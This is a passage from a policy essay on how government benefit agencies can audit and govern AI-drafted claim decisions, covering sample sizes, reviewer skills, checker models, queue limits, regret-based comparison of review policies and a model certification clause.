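| 1 million | 3,003 | 0.3% | 20,000 | 60 |
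| 10 million | 3,011 | 0.03% | 200,000 | 60 |

When the number of claims rises a hundredfold, auditors have to check only 87 more. At three hours a claim, the whole audit takes about 9,000 hours at any of these volumes, which is the work of five to six full-time staff. Measuring accuracy therefore need never become the bottleneck. Greater precision is expensive, however, because halving the margin of error quadruples the number of claims to check.

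The last two columns show that at 10 million claims, auditors find only about 60 of the 200,000 wrong decisions. The other people affected benefit only if the auditors identify a common cause and the agency then searches all its claims for it.

DWP works on this scale. For its 2025–26 estimates, its auditors reviewed 13,043 claims, or 0.05 percent of those in payment, including 3,998 Universal Credit claims and 1,496 State Pension claims, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The results come out about seven months after the main period they cover, which is too slow to catch a faulty software update. An agency that changes its software often could spread the same sample over the year and check the results weekly, though only large jumps in the error rate would show up quickly.

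American unemployment audits are much smaller. Under the US Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2005), a state that issued at least 100,000 eligibility decisions of this kind in the previous year must examine 100 of them each quarter, and a smaller state must examine 60. Half of the sample must concern why a job ended. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019), a federal filing, shows that the large states issued between 106,169 and 765,078 decisions each in 2018, yet all had the same minimum sample. The table above shows why the biggest state hardly needs a bigger sample than the others.

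A quarterly sample of 100 decisions gives only a rough estimate of how many of a state's decisions meet the federal standard. If the true figure is 75 percent, a sample of 100 could easily give anything from 66 to 84 percent, and a sample of 60 anything from 64 to 86. Samples of this size can reveal that a state is doing very badly, but they can't show whether new software has doubled the rate of wrong decisions from 2 to 4 percent. In a sample of 100, auditors would expect to find two errors before the change and four after it, and a difference that small often arises by chance.

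### Errors in a small group

A random sample of all claims can also miss a serious problem in a small group. If people who apply in a particular language make up 1 percent of claimants, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the software got 2 percent of their claims wrong, auditors would more often than not find no errors among those 30. Even at an error rate of 10 percent, they would expect to find only about three.

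To measure the group's error rate as precisely as everyone else's, auditors need about 3,000 claims from the group. They would have to draw 300,000 claims at random to get that many, so sampling the group separately takes far less work. An agency that decides only 100,000 claims a year has 1,000 from the group and would need to check about 750 of them.

An agency needs fewer claims if it only tests whether a group's rate is higher than the general rate. With about 500 claims from the group, it has a four-in-five chance of detecting that the group's rate is 4 percent when the general rate is 2 percent. But it has to know who belongs to the group, and DWP's experience with its questionnaire shows that an agency often won't know this.

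### Waiting for the claimant to ask

Reviewing decisions only on request costs the agency little and brings in the person who knows most about the case, but it misses wrongful refusals that people don't appeal. Patients in private Medicare plans appeal about 12 percent of refusals. If a state wrongly refused 2,000 people and they appealed at that rate, roughly 1,770 of them would never get a review.

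Some people don't know that the decision is wrong. A notice that gives no specific reason leaves them nothing to dispute, and someone who receives $40 a week too little may assume the agency calculated the amount correctly. Others can't reach the agency. Ho and colleagues cite researchers who made 2,000 calls to state offices in 2021 and found that fewer than 40 percent of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person. Missouri's food assistance agency refused people for missing an interview that was almost impossible to schedule because the agency had too few staff. People who couldn't reach the agency for an interview would probably also struggle to reach it to complain.

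People also have to decide whether an uncertain gain is worth the effort, often while looking for work or dealing with an illness. Those with a lawyer, good English or a confident relative are more likely to request a review. The requests therefore don't reliably show where the errors are, and Ho and colleagues doubt that appeals make the system as a whole much more accurate.

An agency can make it easier to request a review by putting a reply button in the notice and treating any new fact a person sends as a request. It can also telephone a random sample of the people it refused who didn't appeal. If 400 calls showed that 10 percent of those refusals were wrong, the true figure would probably be between 7 and 13 percent, and the agency could estimate how many wrong refusals its appeals figures leave out.

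### Keeping staff in practice

When claims are selected for review by risk, reviewers stop seeing ordinary claims and spend all day on disputes and missing evidence, which is tiring and takes longer per claim. They may also forget how to decide an ordinary claim from scratch, which they would have to do if the software failed.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a field experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once it was gone. A version that tutored them largely avoided the loss. Experienced adjudicators may keep their skills longer because they aren't learning something new. But if they do lose a skill, they won't have time to recover it during an outage. Glaze and colleagues report that new staff at Social Security's appeals office once took 18 months to become fully productive,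 and that better training reduced this to five months.

The random audit gives staff the most useful practice if they decide the sampled claims before they see the software's answer. With 3,000 claims a year shared among 14 reviewers, each would decide four or five a week. It is uncertain whether that is enough practice, but an agency could find out by switching off the software in one office for a day and measuring how quickly and accurately people work.

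The claim with the most harm at stake may not be the most useful one to check today, because review can also improve both the reviewer and the AI. Heydari models a process with three parts, all of which must be right. For an unemployment claim, these might be the wage check, the reason the job ended and the notice. A specialist has time to review one part of one case in each period. Each review gives her practice, which may make her better at catching errors, and each error she corrects may improve the AI.

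Over 30 periods, the best policy that responds to this learning yields about 29.2 correct cases, after subtracting the cost of review and giving later cases slightly less weight. Choosing the part at random yields 26.3, and the best schedule fixed in advance 26.6. A simple rule does almost exactly as well as the best policy. Under this rule, a person reviews the part where the AI is least accurate, and ties go to the part with the most capable specialist.

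Nearly all the advantage over a fixed schedule disappears if the AI can't learn from corrections, so an agency should expect little benefit if its supplier never uses corrections to improve the AI. The model also assumes that the AI starts out getting 40 percent of each part wrong and that people never forget. Its rule generally ends review once the AI has reached its best level, which would leave nobody able to take over if people's skills fade without practice.

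### A second AI as the checker

A second AI can check every decision for very little money, which no team of human reviewers can do. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first AI.

If an automated system makes 5,000 decisions a week and 100 are wrong, a checking system that catches 90 percent of errors, whatever their cause, would leave ten. But if both systems have misread the same rule, and this causes half the errors, the checking system misses those 50, catches 45 of the others and leaves 55. It catches half as many errors as expected from its test score, and the remaining errors look safe because the two systems agree on them.

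Buying the checking model from a different supplier may reduce how often both models make the same mistake, because they have different weaknesses. It won't help with errors that come from outside the models, such as a document missing from the file or a faulty agency policy like Michigan's wage averaging.

The agency can measure how often the checker misses the decision system's errors by testing it on errors that human auditors found in a random sample of decisions. If the checker misses 30 out of 60, its true miss rate is probably between 37 and 63 percent. The auditors must work without seeing either system's answer, or they may miss the same errors.

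Even a checker with this much overlap could save a lot of work by selecting cases for people to review. If it also wrongly flags 3 percent of the 4,900 correct decisions, it flags 192 claims in total, of which 45 contain errors. At 21 minutes each, people can review them in 67 hours, compared with 1,750 hours for all 5,000 claims. The checker misses the other 55 errors, so people have to look for those through random audits.

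### Limits on the review queue

Every selection method leaves some claimants waiting for a human reviewer, most often those with irregular incomes or unusual documents. In the opinion piece *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, do Nascimento urges agencies to set a maximum age for cases in the queue and decide in advance when they will add staff, change the threshold or pause automation. He also wants them to publish the age of the oldest case and the wait that 90 percent of people do not exceed.

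An agency should start hiring when the queue has grown for two or three weeks in a row, well before the wait reaches the limit, and use overtime or borrowed staff while new adjudicators train. The eight reviewers in the earlier example finish 800 claims a week while 1,000 arrive, so after eight weeks the queue holds 1,600 claims and the wait is two weeks. Training a new adjudicator takes about another eight weeks, so an agency that starts hiring then is about two months late.

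Pausing automation shortens the review queue only if the software is creating the work, as when a fraud model sends staff more accusations than they can check. Pausing software that approves simple claims by itself sends those claims to the same overloaded staff.

The reversal rate, the share of referred decisions that reviewers change, helps an agency choose a remedy. If the rate jumps from 10 to 20 percent in a week with 400 reviews, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency should look for a software fault before hiring more reviewers. A low rate suggests that the software is referring too many sound decisions, provided reviewers are still checking them carefully.

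An agency can also meet a time limit by referring fewer claims for human review, as the deferral model of Saketos and colleagues does automatically when the queue grows. Waiting times would stay within the limit while more people received wrong decisions that nobody had checked. To prevent this, the agency should publish the share of claims it refers alongside the waiting times, and require a senior official to approve any change in the referral threshold.

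Do Nascimento proposes that agencies should normally suspend harmful consequences until a person has reviewed the case. Someone already receiving benefits would keep them, and her appeal deadline wouldn't run out while she waited. By contrast, DWP withholds advances until a caseworker responds, although the delay is typically only a day. Under this proposal, the agency would provisionally pay a new claimant such as the clerk once the maximum wait had passed, but she could end up in debt if it later decided against her.

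## Rules that hold up whether AI improves slowly, quickly or unevenly

How many claims an agency should send to human reviewers depends on its software's accuracy, which can change faster than a legislature can amend a law. A rule requiring a person to review every decision might protect the stock clerk from bad software this year, but in three years it might only delay her money. If the legislature drops the rule because this year's software is good, a faulty update could leave her with no protection.

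Nobody has a reliable forecast of AI progress, but researchers have developed ways to choose a policy without one. These methods are designed for "deep uncertainty", when experts can't agree on how likely the possible futures are. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes one of them, robust decision-making, as a way to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Planners have used it for climate policy and water supply, and *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar methods to AI governance.

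A robust policy does acceptably well in every plausible future, even if it is the best in none. One way to measure this is regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy for the future that arrives. If C(i, j) is the cost of policy i in future j, then

regret = C(i, j) − the lowest cost of any policy in future j.

An agency can work out the regret of each policy in every future, then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It doesn't have to say how likely any future is.

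### Four futures

Software might stay error-prone, at least in benefit agencies. They often use weaker models than the ones in the news, as Colorado's agency did in its trial. Ho and colleagues tested generative chatbots that answer questions about unemployment benefits in five states. Florida's chatbot correctly handled the complicated task of working out which months of earnings count towards a claim, but it also got wrong whether $7,000 is more than $4,500.

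Software might instead become better than staff at routine claims but remain worse at disputed ones. Much of the 2026 evidence fits this pattern, including the models' perfect scores on one UK citizenship rule, in a test that did not require them to establish the facts.

AI might also overtake staff on nearly all claims. In *AI in government*, Lewis (January 2026) predicted that AI's effect on government would be uneven and incremental, and that systems needing little human guidance were very far off. AI has improved a great deal since then, especially in mathematics and programming, so it would be risky to write that prediction into law. Lewis is more convincing about institutions. She points out that federal retirement files are stored underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania, and that software which reads a scanned file in seconds barely helps if someone still has to fetch the paper.

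Finally, software might be accurate on average but occasionally fail on many claims at once. A single fault can affect every claim, as VA's automated survivors' decisions showed. Mississippi's chatbot gave the maximum weekly benefit as $275, when the law set it at $235. Ho and colleagues suspect that it had picked up the figure from a bill that never passed. If software that decides claims made that mistake, it could overpay everyone entitled to the maximum. Such failures matter more as agencies adopt more AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed over 3,600 uses in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

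### Three policies compared

The reviewer described earlier corrects half of the software's mistakes and wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct decisions. If that reviewer checks every claim, 3.47 percent of claims end up wrong when the software errs on 1 percent, 5.35 percent when it errs on 5 percent, 7.7 percent when it errs on 10 percent, and 17.1 percent when it errs on 30 percent.

Review also delays claims. The table below counts this delay as 1 point, which assumes that delaying 100 claims does as much harm as one wrong decision. Without review, the table counts only the software's error rate.

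A third policy switches between these two. Auditors keep measuring the software's error rate, and the agency reviews every claim when the rate is high enough to make review worthwhile, and none otherwise. With these figures, that threshold is about 7.5 percent of claims. The table assumes a loss of 0.2 points from measuring.

| Future | Software's error rate | Review everything: cost (regret) | No review: cost (regret) | Switch on measured error: cost (regret) |
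|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays error-prone | 10% | 8.7 (0) | 10 (1.3) | 8.9 (0.2) |
| Passes staff on routine claims | 5% | 6.35 (1.35) | 5 (0) | 5.2 (0.2) |
| Passes staff on nearly all claims | 1% | 4.47 (3.47) | 1 (0) | 1.2 (0.2) |
| Widespread failure, in the year it happens | 30% | 18.1 (0) | 30 (11.9) | 18.3 (0.2) |
| Largest regret | | 3.47 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

Switching is never the best policy, because measuring carries a penalty, but it is always close to the best. The penalty of 0.2 points is a guess, but switching would still have the smallest worst-case regret if the penalty were 3 points.

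People who disagree about AI could therefore agree on switching. Suppose two officials both expect the software to err on 1 percent of claims unless it fails badly. One puts the chance of a widespread failure at 5 percent and the other at 40 percent. If they had to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, the first would review nothing and the second would review everything, because full review has the lower expected cost only when the chance of failure is above about 23 percent. But switching has a lower expected cost than either for any chance between about 2 and 94 percent.

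All this assumes that the agency notices the failure at once. If it takes six months, claimants face a 30 percent error rate with no review during that time, and the regret of switching rises from 0.2 to about 6 points, which is worse than the 3.47 points for reviewing everything. Switching keeps its advantage only if the agency detects the failure and restores review within about 14 weeks. A quarterly audit like the one for US unemployment decisions would be barely fast enough, and annual estimates like the UK's for benefit errors would be much too slow.

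When reviewers are good, an agency has less time to detect a failure if switching is to do better than reviewing everything. If reviewers catch 80 percent of mistakes and wrongly change only 1 percent of correct decisions, the largest regret from reviewing everything is about 1.2 points. Switching then does better only if the agency detects the failure within about 16 days.

Comparing rules by their largest regret is cautious because it gives an unlikely disaster as much weight as a likely one. In the officials' example with a half-year lag, switching still has a lower expected cost than either alternative if the chance of failure is between about 3 and 35 percent. However, a legislature that can't get timely measurements but has good reviewers could reasonably keep them checking everything.

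The table also shows that review is a poor remedy for a widespread failure, since it leaves 17.1 percent of decisions wrong. Withdrawing the faulty software is far better. If the previous version erred on 1 percent of claims and the agency restored it after two weeks, the loss over the year would be about 2.3 points instead of 18. Ho and colleagues note that White House guidance on buying AI recommends requiring suppliers to restore an earlier version when a new one falls short. Restoring it won't help if the failure comes from a change in the law, because the old version would misapply the new law too.

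### What the law would have to say

A law based on measured error should set separate limits for each type of claim. Suppose the software's overall error rate is 5 percent, with 3.3 percent on routine claims and 20 percent on the tenth of claims that are disputed. Reviewing only the disputed claims lowers the total cost to about 4.3 points before the cost of measuring, which is better than reviewing everything or nothing.

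The law also needs one error-rate limit for reducing review and a higher one for restoring it. With a single limit of 7.5 percent, an agency whose software errs on about 7.5 percent of claims would keep reducing and restoring review because of chance differences between samples. The agency should have to prove that the software is accurate before it reduces review, but a strong sign that the software is making too many errors should be enough to restore it. Restoring review should also be automatic, because a manager with a backlog has an incentive to delay it by asking for another month of data.

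Permission to reduce review should expire, so that the agency has to produce fresh evidence to renew it. A requirement to review should expire too, unless the agency can show that its reviewers correct more harm than they cause. Otherwise the law would require yearly tests of the software but none of the reviewers. Staggering the expiry dates would help, since reviewers could not cope if permission for every type of claim ran out in the same week.

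When claims surge, delay does more harm. If a long queue raises that harm from 1 point to 5, review is worthwhile only when the software errs on more than about 15 percent of claims. Emergency powers should let the agency speed up payments but not refusals.

A clause combining these rules might read as follows, where "the auditor" means a body outside the agency, such as a state audit office.

An employee must review each decision that software drafts before the agency issues it, unless the auditor has certified that class of decision. Approvals and refusals are separate classes, and the auditor may not certify allegations of fraud. The auditor may certify a class if a random sample of at least 600 recent decisions shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the software gets fewer than 5 percent wrong. The auditor must then check 60 randomly chosen decisions a week in each certified class. Certification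 ends after 12 months, or sooner if the auditor finds 10 errors in one week or 20 in four weeks, or if two weeks pass without a check. If certification ends because of errors, the agency must withdraw the faulty version of the software and reopen every refusal it issued using that version. The agency must keep enough trained employees to review every refusal within ten working days. In an emergency, the agency may issue approvals without prior review for up to 90 days, but it may not use this power to refuse, reduce, end or reclaim a payment.

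A class would pass the first test with up to about 19 errors in 600 decisions. Once certified, software that errs on 3 percent of claims would almost never set off either alarm. If its error rate jumped to 30 percent, the weekly check would detect this in the first week about 99 times in 100. A rise to 10 percent would set off the four-week alarm about five times in six.

If each check takes three hours, a certified class needs about five full-time auditors, which is reasonable for a class with hundreds of thousands of claims a year. In a class with 2,000, the auditors would have to check more decisions than the agency makes, so small classes should normally stay under human review.

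The staffing rule is a compromise. Suppose software drafts 5,000 decisions a week, including 1,500 refusals. If each review takes 21 minutes, the agency needs 50 people to review everything or 15 to review only the refusals. An agency that keeps 15 reviewers could protect claimants from unchecked refusals, but it would have to delay approvals, issue them unchecked or use its emergency power. If staff had to decide claims from scratch, 15 people would get through far fewer than 1,500 a week.

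### Evaluation instead of a signature

Ho and colleagues, who think due process requires agencies to evaluate the whole system of people and software, would support most of this. They point out that a final human sign-off comes too late to correct a badly designed tool and turns civil servants into auditors of outputs they can't explain. They would have staff set the tests before a system goes live, monitor it afterwards, and decide appeals and hard cases.

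They also want the U.S. Department of Labor to reinterpret its rule that software may decide a claim only when the facts "lead to only one conclusion". They would have the rule cover any decision where evaluation shows that people do better with AI than alone. For example, if staff erred on 15 percent of cases with a fraud-detection tool and 25 percent without it, the evidence would lead to one conclusion about which method to use.

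This reading stretches the rule's wording too far, and a court might well reject it. The rule is about the facts of a claim, and a method that gets 15 percent of cases wrong leaves plenty of room for a second conclusion about any one of them. It would be safer for the department or Congress to replace the rule with one that explicitly depends on measured accuracy.

Ho and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue for comparing AI with the existing system. An agency that must evaluate software but not its own staff has a reason to keep a bad manual process, because nobody is measuring it. They also propose lighter rules for small pilots that have a fallback. The sample clause has no such exemption, and it probably needs one, since an agency can't collect 600 realistic decisions without trying the software somewhere. The agency could run the software alongside staff and compare the results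 without issuing the software's decisions. That takes staff time, but the software's output wouldn't affect any claimant's case.

### How much procedure an agency can carry

Pahlka (2024) would worry about what happens to the clause after it becomes law. She has worked on government technology for years, including California's unemployment system during the pandemic. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, she argues that sensible safeguards become more rigid as they pass down through a bureaucracy, because each office adds its own instructions and nobody wants to be blamed for leaving something out.

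Her main example is a federal law on information security that offers about 300 controls for protecting software. Teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their system, but she says compliance officers make them implement all 300. This can add months or years and takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

Something similar could happen here. A state office might respond to the rule on 60 weekly checks by requiring a 40-page form for each one, and the auditors would soon fall behind. The clause is meant to limit this by specifying what the auditor must count and what follows from the count, while leaving the method open. Pahlka also cites an average of four years for a US agency to make a rule with public consultation. If changing the 5 percent limit took that long, the new limit would be out of date before it took effect. The legislature could let the auditor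 change the limit within a fixed range, say 3 to 7 percent, after publishing the reasons.

Pahlka accepts that AI needs constraints, but she thinks competent staff matter more. At California's unemployment agency, a handful of the 5,000 staff understood individual parts of the computer system, and no one understood how the parts worked together. Such an agency could follow the sample clause exactly and learn that its software had failed, but have nobody who could explain why. The minimum staff should therefore include people who understand the software as well as people who can decide claims.

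Caputo calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but expert decisions are hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. Since the first federal railroad commission in 1887, American law has usually responded by adding procedure, which has slowed government and left it hard to understand.

His solution is to move scrutiny from individual decisions to the system that makes them. An agency would keep a file on each AI system covering its purpose, test results, known faults, changes and the officials responsible for it. If an update changed an outcome, such as the share of disability claims approved, by more than a preset amount, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effect. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed a proper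 audit, though a claimant could still win by finding a specific flaw.

The presumption gives agencies a reason to invest in audits, but it could reward weak ones, like the VA check that gave faulty evidence summaries a perfect score. Courts should therefore ask both whether the agency completed the audit and how many errors an independent auditor found.

Caputo says his proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what is being overseen. He concedes that if audit costs keep pace with complexity, the new file would just add more paperwork.

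He is probably right about the number of claims, since the size of a random audit hardly depends on it. Software updates are more of a problem. Suppose an agency has ten certified classes, its supplier updates the software every month, and each update requires a fresh sample of 600 decisions in every class. Auditors would have to check 72,000 decisions a year, which would take more than 120 full-time staff.

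The agency could avoid most of that work by keeping a bank of claims that auditors have already decided. A computer can run each new version on the whole bank overnight, and people need to review only the answers that changed. The supplier must not see the bank, or it could tune the software to those claims. Tests on old claims also won't show how the software handles a new law or a new kind of job, so the weekly checks on live decisions would have to continue.

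### The case for a fixed human duty

Veterans of Foreign Wars wants a person to review every decision on AI-assisted claims. Lewis expects a lasting need for human legal and ethical judgement that AI can't replace, though she doesn't ask for a person on every claim.

A fixed duty has practical advantages. The clerk's lawyer doesn't need to hire a statistician to ask whether a person reviewed her claim. The duty still applies if the legislature cuts the audit budget, and it keeps trained staff in their jobs, so they are available when the software fails. It also has the smaller worst-case regret if the agency would take more than about 14 weeks to notice a failure.

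But a fixed duty also depends on measurement, because it protects people only if reviewers check the drafts. If they approve every draft without checking it, reviewing everything scores 1 point worse than no review in all four futures, because claimants wait longer for the same decisions. An agency can't know whether its reviewers are checking drafts unless someone tests them.

A duty to have a person decide is easiest to defend where accuracy isn't the main concern. An accusation of fraud puts blame on someone, and a novel case may require an official to decide what the law ought to mean. A legislature can permanently require a person for those decisions and use measured error rates to determine which others need one. Someone who believes respect always requires a human decision would reject that compromise, however low the error rate.

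### Whether agencies would follow the rules

Once an error rate has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. An agency that loses its certification has to find dozens of reviewers, so its managers would benefit from a narrow definition of "error" or a sample full of easy claims.

The history of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows that outside checks can help. Ho and colleagues describe how Congress had its audit office test the IRS telephone helpline in 1978, when about 87 percent of the answers were correct. The IRS disputed the auditors' methods for years, then set up its own test calls in 1988. The audit office checked the new system and found that the results matched those of its own tests. The auditors also examined a 1989 trial of software that guided staff through a taxpayer's question and seemed to raise accuracy by 21 percentage points. They found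 that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the agency did more testing.

Keeping the measure out of decisions about pay and promotion also helps. In 1998 Congress barred the IRS from using tax enforcement results to judge its employees or set their goals. A benefits law could forbid agencies to base managers' bonuses on whether a class keeps its certification. The sample clause ends certification when checks stop, so an agency gains nothing by withholding data. None of this would catch an error that the auditor and the agency both make, such as misreading the law in the same way. Appeal decisions are a useful second check because neither the agency nor the auditor controls them.

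A harder objection to switching is that an agency can't bring back staff it has dismissed. If it detects a failure in two weeks and trains new reviewers in eight, the regret from switching is about 2.5 points, still less than the regret from reviewing everything. But eight weeks of training doesn't produce an experienced adjudicator, and hiring also takes time. If the agency needs a year to rebuild its staff, switching is no better than having no review.

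The objection is right about dismissals, which are much harder to reverse than a reduction in review. An agency should therefore reduce review well before it reduces staff. It could move reviewers to audits, appeals and disputed claims for at least a year, ideally until the software has successfully handled a change in the law. If the software turns out to be excellent, the agency will have paid for more staff than it needed, but it can cut staff later more easily than it can rebuild a skilled workforce.

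Critics also expect agencies to loosen rules readily and almost never tighten them. Pahlka expects the opposite, that officials afraid of blame will make safeguards so strict that nobody can use AI. There are examples of both. VA stopped routine checks on staff who override its rating software, and New York replaced much of its law on automated benefits two months after passing it. But Pahlka says federal compliance officers insist on all 300 security controls. The difference seems to depend on what officials get blamed for. Someone who approves new software is blamed if it fails, while someone running an established system is more likely to be blamed for the backlog.

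The same agency could therefore be too cautious about buying software and too careless about checking it later. Under the sample clause, the agency can tighten review on its own but needs the auditor's agreement to loosen it. A legislature could still repeal the clause or leave the auditor without staff. If the auditor had no staff, certification would end after two weeks and the reviewers would have to return.

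If the agency ignored the clause, claimants would have to go to court. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision a faulty system has made could overwhelm an agency and harm people who had received correct decisions. He would usually have courts order specific repairs, and cancel decisions only if, for example, the system had systematically refused eligible people. Reopening only the refusals, as the clause requires, would be more manageable. Courts can also demand figures. Ho and colleagues report that the judge in the Missouri case over food assistance interviews ordered the agency to measure how long callers waited and how many refusals came from missed interviews. If the law made the auditor publish its weekly error counts, claimants would have that kind of evidence before they sued.
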